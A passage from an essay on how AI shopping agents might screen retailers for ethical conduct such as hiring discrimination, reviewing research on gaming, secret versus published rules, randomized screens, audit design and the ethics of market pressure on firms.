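That worry is justified less often than officials suggest, according to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They argue that publishing a piece of information makes gaming seriously worse only if four conditions hold:

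1. The screen measures the conduct imperfectly.
2. The information concerns something that firms can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change raises a firm's score without making the firm more deserving.

Publishing the names on the fictitious applications would meet all four conditions, because a retailer could treat only those applicants fairly. Publishing the standard of equal contact rates mostly fails the fourth, because a retailer that meets it for all applicants no longer discriminates at that stage. Publishing the fact that the audit stops at callbacks falls in between, because a retailer could start discriminating at interviews instead.

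Secrecy also protects the operator. Cofone and Strandburg warn that an operator can cite gaming as a reason to hide its own mistakes, bias or lack of effort. Shoppers are unlikely to notice, because they cannot judge a screen's quality even after using it. To address this, the operator could publish facts that firms cannot use for gaming, such as how often the screen makes mistakes and which groups they affect. If a hiring screen wrongly failed small firms much more often than large ones, the operator would have to explain why or disclose more. It could also show exploitable details only to an outside auditor.

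### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also make a screen less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

error when firms must guess the rule − error when the rule is published.

If the price is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

In the earlier example, an operator wants to pass every firm with a true contact gap of 10% or less. It sets the cutoff at 5% because any firm can easily take five points off its measured gap, but no more. Suppose it screens 100 firms whose true gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. If it publishes the cutoff, firms with true gaps of 5% to 10% lower their measured gaps to 5% and pass. Firms with larger gaps cannot reach 5%, so the operator makes no mistakes.

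Now suppose the operator hides the cutoff and the firms guess that it is 6%. Those with gaps of 6% to 10% lower them to 6%, and those with gaps of 5% to 6% do nothing because they think they already pass. All 25 fail, although they deserve to pass, so the price of opacity is 25 percentage points. A guess of 5.1% would also make all 25 fail, because each firm stops as soon as it thinks it has done enough.

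If the firms guess 4% instead, most of them do more than they need to and pass. Only the five with gaps of 9% to 10% fail, because they think the cutoff is out of reach and don't try.

The result is different if the operator makes no allowance for gaming and sets the cutoff at 10%:

| Cutoff | Published | Hidden, and firms guess one point too high | Hidden, and firms guess one point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
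| 5% | No mistakes | 25 firms wrongly fail | 5 firms wrongly fail |
| 10% | 25 firms wrongly pass | No mistakes | 20 firms wrongly pass |

The price of opacity is negative with the 10% cutoff, and Ghalme and colleagues also find cases where it is negative. In these examples, secrecy helps an operator that hasn't allowed for gaming and hurts one that has.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the rule can change a verdict only from pass to fail. Some of the passes it removes were mistakes, but no more than the total number of mistakes the published rule makes. Secrecy is therefore certain to increase the error rate if it changes the verdict for a share of firms more than twice the published rule's error rate.

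They also ran a simulation using real data on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. The operator used a rule designed to withstand gaming by applicants who knew it. Each simulated applicant had to infer the rule from a sample of other people's results, then adjusted details such as their use of credit. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. The simulation shows that the effect can be large, but because the applicants' behavior was simulated, it doesn't establish how large the effect would be for a shopping screen.

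The model treats all of these adjustments as gaming, but a firm that reforms faces the same problem. If it lowers its true gap from 9% to 6% and still fails a secret 5% cutoff, it may conclude that reform isn't worthwhile.

### Telling firms part of the rule

An operator can also publish part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies firms that start with beliefs about which rule the operator uses. The operator can rule out some of the possibilities, but only truthfully. Each firm then updates its beliefs and decides whether trying to pass is worth the cost.

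The following example adapts a construction from one of their proofs. Passing is worth $12 million to a firm, and each point off its measured gap costs $1 million. The operator still wants to pass firms with true gaps of up to 10%, but its cutoff is now 2%. The firms think there is a 50% chance that the cutoff is 2%, and a 25% chance each of two stricter rules that none of them could afford to meet. A firm will spend up to $12 million multiplied by its estimated chance of success. For the same 100 firms, the results are:

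| What the operator tells firms | Chance that firms give the 2% cutoff | Largest true gap that passes | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact cutoff | 100% | 14% | 20 firms wrongly pass |
| That it doesn't use one of the stricter rules | 67% | 10% | None |
| Nothing | 50% | 8% | 10 firms wrongly fail |

The partial announcement gives deserving firms enough confidence to try, while other firms still find trying too risky. A stricter published cutoff would not work as well here, because even with a cutoff of 0%, firms with true gaps of up to 12% would pass.

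This would be hard in practice. The operator has to know what firms believe and what gaming costs them, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement can be computationally intractable. The method also relies on honest firms continuing to worry about a rule the operator doesn't use.

Another of their results is easier to apply. When a screen compares a single score with a cutoff at least as strict as the true standard, publishing the whole rule minimizes the number of deserving firms that fail. Publishing nothing lets no more undeserving firms pass than publishing the whole rule does. An operator that cares most about not excluding deserving firms should therefore publish the whole rule.

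Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that firms are more cautious. The operator announces several possible rules and secretly picks one, and firms make an effort only if they can satisfy every rule on the list. In this model, announcing a range for the threshold has the same effect as making it more expensive for firms to change their scores. This can reduce gaming, but it gives the operator no new way to tell good firms from bad ones.

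Being vague about what the screen checks can do more. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of an employer that says its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates have to prepare for both to be sure of passing. A screen operator could likewise announce that it will check either callbacks or interview invitations, and a retailer would have to be fair at both stages to be sure of passing.

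On artificial data chosen to illustrate the effect, Hikri and Rosenfeld's method classified 88.4% of cases correctly with one published rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. On real employment data with simulated behavior, accuracy rose as they allowed more vagueness but leveled off at a moderate amount. When they designed a rule for publication and made it vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance on those data. An operator that wants a vague screen therefore has to design it that way from the start.

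### Rules that change

An operator might try to stay ahead of firms by regularly changing a secret rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an operator that judges applicants one at a time and updates its rule as it learns. Applicants cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

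Keeping each rule secret instead of publishing it can multiply the operator's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or about ten if γ is 0.9. This is because applicants keep responding to the old rules for some time after the operator has found a better one. For example, if a hiring screen switched from callbacks to job offers without telling anyone, retailers would keep working on their callbacks, and some that were willing to meet the new standard would fail it.

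In other cases, the number of mistakes grows with the number of kinds of applicant that can make themselves look the same. An applicant who misjudges the rule may change their details and still fail. The operator then cannot tell what the applicant was originally like, so it learns less from its mistake.

These are worst cases, and the operator in the model never picks its rule at random. But an operator that changes its criteria without notice should expect some of the resulting failures to be its own fault.

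### Announced and unannounced checks

The research so far mostly concerns secret rules. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when it is better to keep only the checks secret. Suppose a city has Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Drivers gain V from each mile they speed and pay a fine of K if they are caught.

If the officers' locations are secret, the expected fine for speeding on any given mile is KG/Z. Drivers obey the limit everywhere if this is more than V, and speed everywhere if it is less. If the city announces the locations, drivers slow down on those G miles, provided that K is more than V, and speed on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

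KG/Z < V < K,

and secrecy is better when KG/Z is greater than V.

To apply this to hiring, suppose a retailer hires for 20 kinds of job and discriminates in all of them. Reforming its hiring would cost $100,000 per kind of job. The operator can audit four kinds a year, and each failed audit costs the retailer K in lost sales.

| Cost of a failed audit (K) | Expected loss per kind of job if audits are secret | Kinds of job reformed if audits are secret | Kinds of job reformed if audits are announced |
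|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $16,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | 0 | 4 |
| $600,000 | $120,000 | 20 | 4 |

Secrecy is the better policy when K is more than $500,000. If K is between $100,000 and $500,000, the retailer would risk secret audits rather than reform, while announced audits would at least protect applicants for four kinds of job. If K is below $100,000, neither policy leads to reform.

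The operator can do better still by announcing only part of its plan. Lazear's example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced before a holiday weekend in 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers on one 250-mile stretch of highway. If K is $300,000, the operator could announce that its four audits will be among 11 named kinds of job. The retailer's expected loss on each kind is then about $109,000, so it reforms all 11.

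In Lazear's model, each offense carries its own fine, whereas a screen might exclude the whole firm after one failed audit, but the conclusion is similar. If the audits are secret, the retailer reforms all 20 kinds of job when exclusion would cost it more than the $2 million needed to reform them, and otherwise reforms nothing. If the operator announces which four kinds it will audit, the retailer reforms those four as long as exclusion would cost it more than $400,000.

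Sharing a screen strengthens the case for secret checks. The more agents use the screen, the more sales a firm loses by failing, and a shared budget can pay for more audits. But agents still make few purchases, so the penalty for failing is probably small for most firms. A new screen with few audits may achieve more by announcing which jobs it will check. It could stop announcing them as its influence grows.

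The right policy also depends on the firm. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the published version of the paper, concludes that learners who find the material hard should know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able learners. A teacher might tell young children which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, but give graduate students only a reading list. Similarly, a retailer that needs to rebuild its whole recruiting system might respond better if it knows which few jobs will be audited, while one that needs only small changes could face checks on any job.

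An operator may also keep its checks secret to make more money. Lazear shows that when tax inspectors are scarce, announcing what they will check prevents more fraud, but keeping it secret brings in more money, because the fines on those caught exceed the tax they would have paid. A screen operator that charged failing firms for a new audit would have a similar reason for secrecy, even when announcing its checks would lead to fairer hiring.

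The model assumes that a check always catches an offender. Hiring audits are less reliable, since even a large one gives only a noisy estimate for each firm. The fictitious applications also have to stay secret under either policy, because announcing an audit of cashier jobs protects every real applicant only if the retailer can't tell which applications are fictitious.

### How long a secret lasts

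Hardt and colleagues warned that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions. Credit scoring is an example. Ghalme and colleagues mention the large amount of online advice on raising a credit score and a German project that collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

Many secret rules are harder to discover than a shopping agent's. Cofone and Strandburg point out that each person usually sees only their own result, and often only the organization that makes the decisions can tell how good those decisions are. With a shopping agent, anyone can pose as a shopper and see what it recommends. A firm can also study a similar model that it runs itself. Bagga and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would partly work, since the writing advice they developed on four models often helped on two others.

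A firm would still need many queries to learn much. Agents leave products out for many reasons, including price, blocked websites and mistakes, so one missing kettle is weak evidence of a firm's ethics grade. The operator could also change the rule whenever it leaks, but might then make the kind of mistakes that Shao and colleagues describe.

Secret tests should last longer when the shopping agent doesn't have their details. If an agent only looks up a retailer's hiring grade, querying it can reveal the grade and perhaps the cutoff, but not which job applications were fictitious. The retailer would have to work that out from the applications it received or learn it from someone involved in the audit. A screen that judges firms by their own written claims lacks this protection, because the agent carries out the test and a firm can keep rewriting its claims until the agent responds favorably.

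### Who can afford to find out

Learning a secret rule costs money, which favors large firms. Suppose working out a screen's cutoff costs $500,000. A retailer with $10 million in sales through agents might well pay that, but a shop with $200,000 in such sales would not.

If the hidden cutoff is 5%, the large retailer could then have a true gap of 9%, lower its measured gap to exactly 5% and pass. A small shop with a true gap of 7% treats applicants better than the retailer does, but it might guess that the cutoff is 6%, lower its measured gap only to 6% and fail. If the hidden cutoff is 10%, the large retailer could pass with a true gap of 14%. The 10% cutoff seemed to work well when every firm guessed too high, but it stops working for any firm that can pay to learn the cutoff.

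Ghalme and colleagues found a similar inequality in the Prosper data, which included a social network. They let each simulated applicant learn only from friends and friends of friends. One well-connected applicant correctly worked out that she would be approved and changed nothing. Another would also have been approved without changes, but nearly everyone she could learn from had been denied. She misjudged the rule and made changes that caused her application to fail.

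Consultants could narrow the gap by learning the rule once and selling it to many small firms. But those firms would be paying for information the operator could have published for free, and firms that wanted to game the screen could buy it too.

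## Randomized screens

Consultants can sell what they learn about a private screen, but nobody can sell the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet. The operator of a randomized screen can therefore publish its criteria, its possible cutoffs and the odds of each, and still leave firms unsure which test they will face. It can draw several things by chance:

| What the operator draws | Example for a hiring screen |
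|---|---|
| Criterion | Callbacks or interview invitations |
| Weights | Whether the gap by race or by gender counts double |
| Threshold | A maximum contact gap anywhere from 5% to 15% |
| Firms to audit | 100 out of 1,000 retailers |
| Auditor | One of ten approved auditing firms |

The operator also chooses how often to make a random draw. An audit takes months, so the operator cannot run a new one for every purchase. But it can keep two finished grades for each retailer, one for callbacks and one for interviews, and pick one at random for each agent query.

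### Why chance can beat a fixed rule

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, by Braverman and Garg, gives an example in which no fixed rule does better than guessing. Half of the firms deserve to pass and have a high score. The others have a low score, but can fake a high one for half of what passing is worth. If the operator passes only firms with high scores, every low-scoring firm fakes one, so all the firms pass and half of the verdicts are wrong. Passing every firm or none is also wrong half the time, and the operator can't require a higher score because none exists.

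If the operator passes every firm with a high score and tosses a coin for each firm with a low one, a low-scoring firm already has a 50% chance of passing. Faking a high score would add only another 50 percentage points, which is worth no more than faking costs, so no firm fakes. The operator then judges all of the deserving firms and half of the others correctly, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 75%.

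Randomization helps less as gaming gets cheaper. If faking a high score costs a fraction c of what passing is worth, the operator has to pass low-scoring firms with probability 1 − c to keep them from faking. Its accuracy is then (1 + c)/2, or only 55% when c is 0.1.

Braverman and Garg also define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what deserving firms spend on gaming. They prove that, for single-score screens and under mild assumptions about costs, the most efficient rule can be one that gives no firm a reason to game. Under such a rule, the chance of passing never rises faster than the cost of raising the score.

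In the earlier example of 100 firms, true contact gaps range from 0 to 20%, and firms with gaps of up to 10% deserve to pass. Lowering its measured gap by one percentage point now costs a firm a tenth of what passing is worth.

| Rule | Wrong verdicts | What deserving firms spend on gaming | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0% | None | On average, half of what passing is worth | 75% |
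| Cutoff drawn evenly between 5% and 15% | 12.5 on average | Nothing | 87.5% |

With the fixed cutoff, only deserving firms can afford to pass, but they pay heavily to do so. With the randomly drawn cutoff, each percentage point a firm takes off its gap raises its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That gain is worth exactly what it costs, so firms leave their scores alone. However, a firm with a gap of 8% fails 30% of the time, and one with a gap of 12% passes 30% of the time, so an operator that cared only about accuracy would keep the fixed cutoff. Some laws may also require the operator to treat identical firms identically. Whether such a lottery is fair is a separate question.

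Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the analysis to screens that use any number of features. Their operator gives each available rule a probability and draws a new rule for every decision. The best randomized rule can never be less accurate than the best fixed one, because the operator is free to give a single rule a probability of 100%. Geary and Gouk argue that it is strictly more accurate under two conditions:

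1. Even the best fixed rule makes some mistakes.
2. At least two fixed rules tie for best, and no single response by firms is ideal against both.

The second condition is plausible when different measurements provide much the same information. For example, callbacks and interview invitations might indicate fair hiring equally well, but a firm that fakes its callbacks does not change its interview invitations by doing so.

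To prove the result, Geary and Gouk have the operator toss a fair coin between the two best rules, f and g. Let R be the error rate of either rule when firms game it as well as they can. With the coin toss, the error rate is

½ × (error rate of f) + ½ × (error rate of g).

Firms cannot respond ideally to both rules at once, so at least one of the two error rates is below R. Neither rate is above R, so their average is below R.

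This argument assumes that the response firms like best is also the one that causes the operator the most mistakes. That is true if only undeserving firms game the screen. But some deserving firms may have to game it to pass, and the coin toss can discourage them too. The best randomized rule is still at least as good as the best fixed one, but it may no longer be better.

### Two screens and a coin toss

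Suppose a retailer has $10 million of sales at stake, and the operator tosses a coin between two screens for hiring discrimination. The retailer fails both unless it games them or reforms, and a trick for one doesn't work on the other. On average, it would net:

| Cost of gaming each screen | One known screen: game it | Coin toss: game one | Coin toss: game both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | $4m | −$1m | −$2m |
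| $4m | $6m | $1m | $2m |
| $1m | $9m | $4m | $8m |

The retailer would buy a $6 million trick to game a known screen, but not one chosen by coin toss, because the trick would then protect only $5 million of sales on average. If each trick costs $1 million, the retailer games both screens and keeps $8 million after paying for both tricks. In general, a random draw among n equally likely screens deters gaming if each trick costs more than 1/n of the sales at stake. The same condition applies to n diverse screens that each control an equal share of sales.

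A retailer deterred from gaming may reform instead. If reform costs $7 million, the retailer would game a known screen that costs $6 million to game, because gaming would net it $4 million and reform only $3 million. When it faces the coin toss, it reforms.

Choosing a screen at random, like using diverse screens, works less well when the work of gaming one screen carries over to another. If half of the work on a $6 million trick carries over to the other screen, gaming both costs $9 million. A retailer that cannot afford to reform will then game both and net $1 million.

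The coin toss can also exclude a firm that deserves to pass. A retailer might hire fairly but have an unusual recruiting system that makes it fail both screens unless it spends $6 million per screen to raise its scores. It would spend the money to pass a known screen, but it gives up if a coin toss decides which screen applies, and the operator loses a firm it meant to approve.

### A draw for every purchase, or one for everyone

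An operator could draw a screen for each purchase or draw one for all agents each quarter. A retailer that passes only one of two screens keeps half of its sales on average either way, but its risk is very different. If V is its yearly sales at stake, p is its chance of passing, and N independent draws each cover an equal share of the sales, the standard deviation of the sales it keeps is

V × √(p(1 − p)/N).

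| Draw | Draws per year | Average sales kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each $10 purchase | 1,000,000 | $5m | $5,000 |
| For all agents, each quarter | 4 | $5m | $2.5m |

With a draw for each purchase, the retailer can expect to end the year within about $10,000 of $5 million, almost the same as if half of all agents always used one screen and half always used the other. With quarterly draws, it has a one in sixteen chance of losing all $10 million and the same chance of losing nothing.

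A firm that cares only about its average profit will respond to both kinds of draw the same way. The difference matters to a firm that dislikes risk or couldn't survive a quarter without sales. Sharing a screen increases that risk. If five operators each made their own quarterly draws for a fifth of the sales, the standard deviation would fall to about $1.1 million.

Risk can change a firm's decision when one screen is easier to game than the other. In this example, the callback screen costs $1 million to game, the interview screen costs $6 million, and reform costs $6.5 million.

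| Response | Average profit | Possible profit with quarterly draws |
|---|---|---|
| Game the callback screen only | $4m | −$1m to $9m |
| Game both screens | $3m | $3m |
| Reform | $3.5m | $3.5m |

When the screen is drawn at random for each purchase, the retailer games the callback screen and nets almost exactly $4 million. When the screen is drawn each quarter, the retailer reforms if it would give up more than $500,000 to avoid the risk.

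### What the risk costs

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies this effect in pay schemes. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If pay rises in proportion to performance and the worker knows the rate for each task, the worker will tend to neglect the harder one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such schemes can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

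The employer can instead commit to a coin toss that decides which task earns the higher rate, and keep the result hidden until the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk then divides their effort more evenly, to insure against neglecting the task that pays more. A larger gap between the two rates strengthens this motive. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who defended unpredictable civil service exams in 1830.

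The coin toss exposes the worker to more risk, so the worker wants higher pay. For any such coin toss, a transparent scheme can produce the same total effort with less risk. The coin toss is therefore worthwhile only if the employer gains enough from balanced effort. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private information about which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both, or if the employer places little value on balance. The coin toss can be better if, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task.

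A large retailer can spread its risk across many products and shareholders, so quarterly draws would probably affect it less than they would affect a small shop. Unlike a worker offered a risky contract, a retailer cannot easily refuse a screen that every agent uses. It would bear the cost of the risk itself or pass some of it on to shoppers. This cost falls only on firms that fail at least one screen in the draw, including honest firms that fail by mistake.

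### Keeping to the draw, and when to reveal it

A randomized screen works only if the operator sticks to it. In Braverman and Garg's first example, nobody fakes a score, so the operator could raise its accuracy from 75% to 100% by quietly failing every low-scoring firm. If firms expected this, they would start faking again and accuracy would fall to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their single-score model, every randomized rule more accurate than the best fixed one creates a similar temptation. The operator therefore needs a way to prove that it conducts its draws honestly.

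It could also commit to using noisier data, since it cannot act on details it never collected. In a hiring audit with few applications, for example, luck would partly decide whether a firm near the cutoff passed. Braverman and Garg give examples in which noise makes a screen more accurate by discouraging gaming, though too much noise would make any screen useless.

A single operator would find it easier to keep a promise to randomize than many competing operators would, as with a promise to give manipulable data less weight. Competing operators would also have to coordinate their odds.

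The operator must also decide when to tell firms the result of the random draw. In the examples so far, firms act before they know it. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, find that this timing can be a mistake for an operator that is still learning which rule works. As in Shao and colleagues' model, the operator judges applicants one at a time, but here an adversary picks the applicants to cause as many mistakes as possible. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang measure the operator's regret, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best fixed rule.

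If applicants know only the odds of each rule when they respond, the operator's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, so the average per applicant need not shrink. If the operator instead draws a rule and announces it before the applicant responds, average regret can shrink toward zero. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that randomness helps against the adversary and transparency helps with the applicants.

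Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, improve on this result with a method that, with announced draws, keeps regret after T applicants within a constant multiple of √(T log H), where H is the number of candidate rules. An operator could not guarantee a better rate even if nobody gamed the screen. They also find that when one of the candidate rules would be perfect, randomizing can reduce mistakes in the short run, but its long-run worst case is about as bad as that of a method that doesn't randomize.

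Real retailers don't arrive in the most damaging possible order, so these results describe a worst case and don't predict what will happen. An operator that already understands how firms respond may do better by hiding the draw, as in Geary and Gouk's model. A new operator might learn more by drawing a rule at random for the year and publishing it.

### Auditors assigned at random

Chance can also decide who does the checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must have an auditor measure their emissions every year. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, often for less than it would cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years at about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. They made four changes:

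- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, while the other plants paid about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made false passes about 80% less likely. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both systems at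 once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors.

The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to random assignment, because the treated plants got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. A plant could more easily bribe its assigned auditor if no one repeated the measurements, and auditors could still win business by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned.

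Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their own towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which each town adopted when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli compares towns that switched earlier with those that switched later and estimates that the reform increased budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%.

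In Italy, and probably to some extent in Gujarat, random assignment helped because it stopped the towns and plants being audited from choosing their auditors. They knew who their auditor was, so the benefit didn't depend on surprise, and a fixed rota that they couldn't influence might have worked as well. The same reasoning applies to ethical screens, because letting firms choose their raters encourages them to shop for favorable ratings.

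A lottery can also choose whom to audit. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) studied Brazilian towns that were randomly selected for audits. Audited towns relied more on merit and less on discretion when they hired staff, and the change lasted four to five years. This is encouraging for hiring audits, but it doesn't show whether a lottery deters misconduct better than a fixed schedule.

### Random crackdowns

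In Lazear's model of announced checks, an operator with few auditors may do better by telling firms where it will look. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) examines how best to divide the checks. It defines a random crackdown as one that targets an arbitrary group, no more likely to offend than anyone else, and warns its members in advance.

Their main example is about crime, but it works equally well for retailers. Out of 100 retailers, 50 never discriminate and the other 50 do unless they are certain to be audited. The operator can audit 50. If it chooses them in secret, each retailer has a 50% chance of an audit, which deters no one, so 50 discriminate. If it instead picks 50 at random and tells them, none of those 50 discriminate. About 25 of the rest do, so announcing the audits halves the number of offenders with the same number of audits.

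The operator should spread its audits evenly, rather than crack down on one group, if each increase in the chance of an audit deters fewer firms than the one before. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the operator never needs more than two groups, one checked heavily and one lightly. Unlike in Lazear's model, the lightly checked group may still face some audits. For a crackdown to work, firms must not be able to switch groups easily, for example by selling through a sister company that isn't on the list.

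Eeckhout and colleagues applied the theory to speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced radar checks on stretches of highway during six-hour periods. On the two main highways, a driver's estimated chance of passing a radar was 20% to 24% during announced periods and 1% to 2% at other times. After adjusting for traffic, time of day and other factors, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 5% to 16% on one highway and 8% to 10% on the other. On a third, shorter road, the estimated reductions were 2% to 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

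These reductions are modest given that the chance of a check rose more than tenfold. The police also scheduled the announcements by mechanical rotation, at least a month in advance, instead of drawing them by lot. Little in the data predicted when they would come, which makes the comparison more credible. But the comparison is between announced and unannounced periods, so it cannot show directly whether the crackdowns prevented more speeding than an even spread of checks would have.

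Checking only one stretch of road would also have been consistent with the theory. Eeckhout and colleagues suggest that the police rotated the checks to share the burden fairly among drivers. A screen operator would have a similar reason to redraw its list of audited retailers each year, because with a permanent list, one retailer would face constant audits while an identical rival faced few or none.

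## What fairness to firms requires

Anyone who rotates audits to share the burden assumes that a screen operator owes firms some fairness. Many people would deny that. A shopper who doesn't buy a kettle takes nothing from the firm that made it, and a shopping agent that skips the kettle seems to take nothing either.

### Can a refusal to buy wrong a firm?

*#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations* (Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser) describes the commonsense view that no company has a right to anyone's business, so a customer who goes elsewhere does not wrong the company. *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract* (Mills and Saprai, 2018) connects this view to freedom of contract, which includes the freedom not to enter a contract. If people may reject a kettle because it is ugly, they can presumably reject it because its maker discriminates.

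The philosopher Waheed Hussain challenged this view in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). He argues that people who use their purchases to change how others behave are taking part in lawmaking, and should accept some of the limits that apply to lawmakers. People who shop only on price and quality are exempt. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote his six conditions, which are roughly that the pressure must:

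1. leave everyone's basic liberties intact
2. serve a reasonable idea of the common good
3. concern something that the democratic process hasn't already addressed
4. come from a representative and deliberative process
5. produce standards that future laws could use
6. raise awareness and, if necessary, put the issue before lawmakers.

Hussain worries, as Lechterman and colleagues explain, that market pressure gives rich and well-organized people more than their share of influence, mixes argument with bargaining, and brings political conflict into a part of life where people who disagree can otherwise cooperate.

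A hiring screen could fail two of the conditions. If an AI company sets it as a default without asking anyone, it doesn't come from a representative process. US law also already bans racial discrimination in hiring, so lawmakers have arguably addressed the issue. A defender of the screen could reply that the audit by Kline and colleagues found large gaps at some firms decades after the ban.

The conditions apply to an operator that sets a default to make firms reform, but not to a shopper who only wants to avoid supporting firms that discriminate and tells an agent not to buy from them.

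Fink and Schubert object that motives can't matter this much. On Hussain's view, a shopper who breaks the conditions could put things right just by caring only about price. They add that one person's boycott often changes nothing, while ordinary shopping on price and quality transforms whole towns. They think Hussain's argument at most supports limits on purchases that actually change society. A popular shared screen would face limits on either view, because it aims to change firms and might succeed.

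MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend "market vigilantism" in *Ethical Consumerism*, arguing that people can improve the world through the market as well as through politics, for example by paying more for fair-trade coffee or threatening to stop buying from a firm that behaves badly. Lechterman and colleagues count them among the writers who give boycotts an important place in democratic politics, at least where the formal process is missing, corrupt or otherwise failing. By that reasoning, a screen for conditions in foreign factories may be easier to justify than a screen for hiring practices at home, because there is no world parliament to regulate the factories.

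This dispute is about who may use market pressure, and neither side holds that a firm has a right to sales. A firm can still have a claim to be judged properly. Nobody has to eat at a particular restaurant, but a critic ought to see its kitchen before telling a million readers that it is dirty.

Mills and Saprai base the right to boycott on conscience and integrity rather than results, because a shopper can rarely know whether enough others will join in. Their argument gives much stronger support to a screen that users chose than to a default they have never heard of, because that default expresses only the operator's conscience.

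An AI company also has its own interests. Lechterman and colleagues propose five conditions for any boycott: a morally important cause, a plausible chance of success, limited harm, a prior attempt at gentler methods, and public demands that make clear what would end the boycott. They set a higher bar for corporations, which need a critically important cause and should be ready to compensate bystanders they seriously harm. One reason is that corporations could use boycotts against competitors. An AI company with a retail partner, for example, could choose criteria that the partner passes and its main rival fails. The AI company would also be directing other people's money, which seems to require at least as much care as withholding its own.

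### Workers, owners and suppliers

When customers leave a retailer because it discriminates, the retailer has little ground for complaint, but a cashier who loses a job as a result has much more. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a boycott of BP hurt the franchisees who ran its gas stations, although they had no part in the spill. In 2014, campaigners boycotted the Dorchester hotels because their owner, the Sultan of Brunei, ruled a country that had passed brutal laws against gay sex. The actor Russell Crowe objected that the hotels' staff would suffer most.

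The textbook chapter *Business response to ethical consumerism* suggests that lower-paid employees deserve particular concern because they can least afford to lose their jobs. An owner who profited from the hiring discrimination, or could have stopped it, has a weaker complaint than an employee who had no say in hiring. A supplier that treats its own applicants fairly may also lose orders when agents stop recommending the retailer that sells its kettles.

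These people have claims even when the verdict on the firm is correct. Mills and Saprai note that some boycotts backfire because the firm finds it easier to cut jobs than to change the practice people object to. A hiring screen could then leave fewer jobs for the Black applicants it was meant to help. An operator could reduce this risk by demoting a firm instead of excluding it, but that would also put less pressure on the firm.

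### Accuracy, like treatment, notice and proportion

A firm's strongest claim is to an accurate verdict. Mills and Saprai mention the worry that boycotters act without a proper standard of evidence. A shared screen can help because its operator can afford a larger audit. Even so, the careful grading in the *Report Card* leaves some pairs of firms in the wrong order. Diverse screens with small budgets will make more mistakes, but each mistake harms a firm less. Under a private screen, a firm may not know enough to notice a mistake. A randomized screen can produce wrong verdicts by design, such as when a random cutoff fails a firm that the operator means to pass.

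Firms can also ask for the same treatment as others with the same record. This is different from asking for accuracy, because an operator that wrongly fails two identical firms has still treated them alike. If two operators disagree about a retailer, each may still be treating like cases alike by its own standard. But an operator that penalizes the 97 firms in the *Report Card* and passes every untested competitor is not treating like cases alike, unless it has some reason to think the untested firms behave better. Secrecy makes such inconsistencies harder to find.

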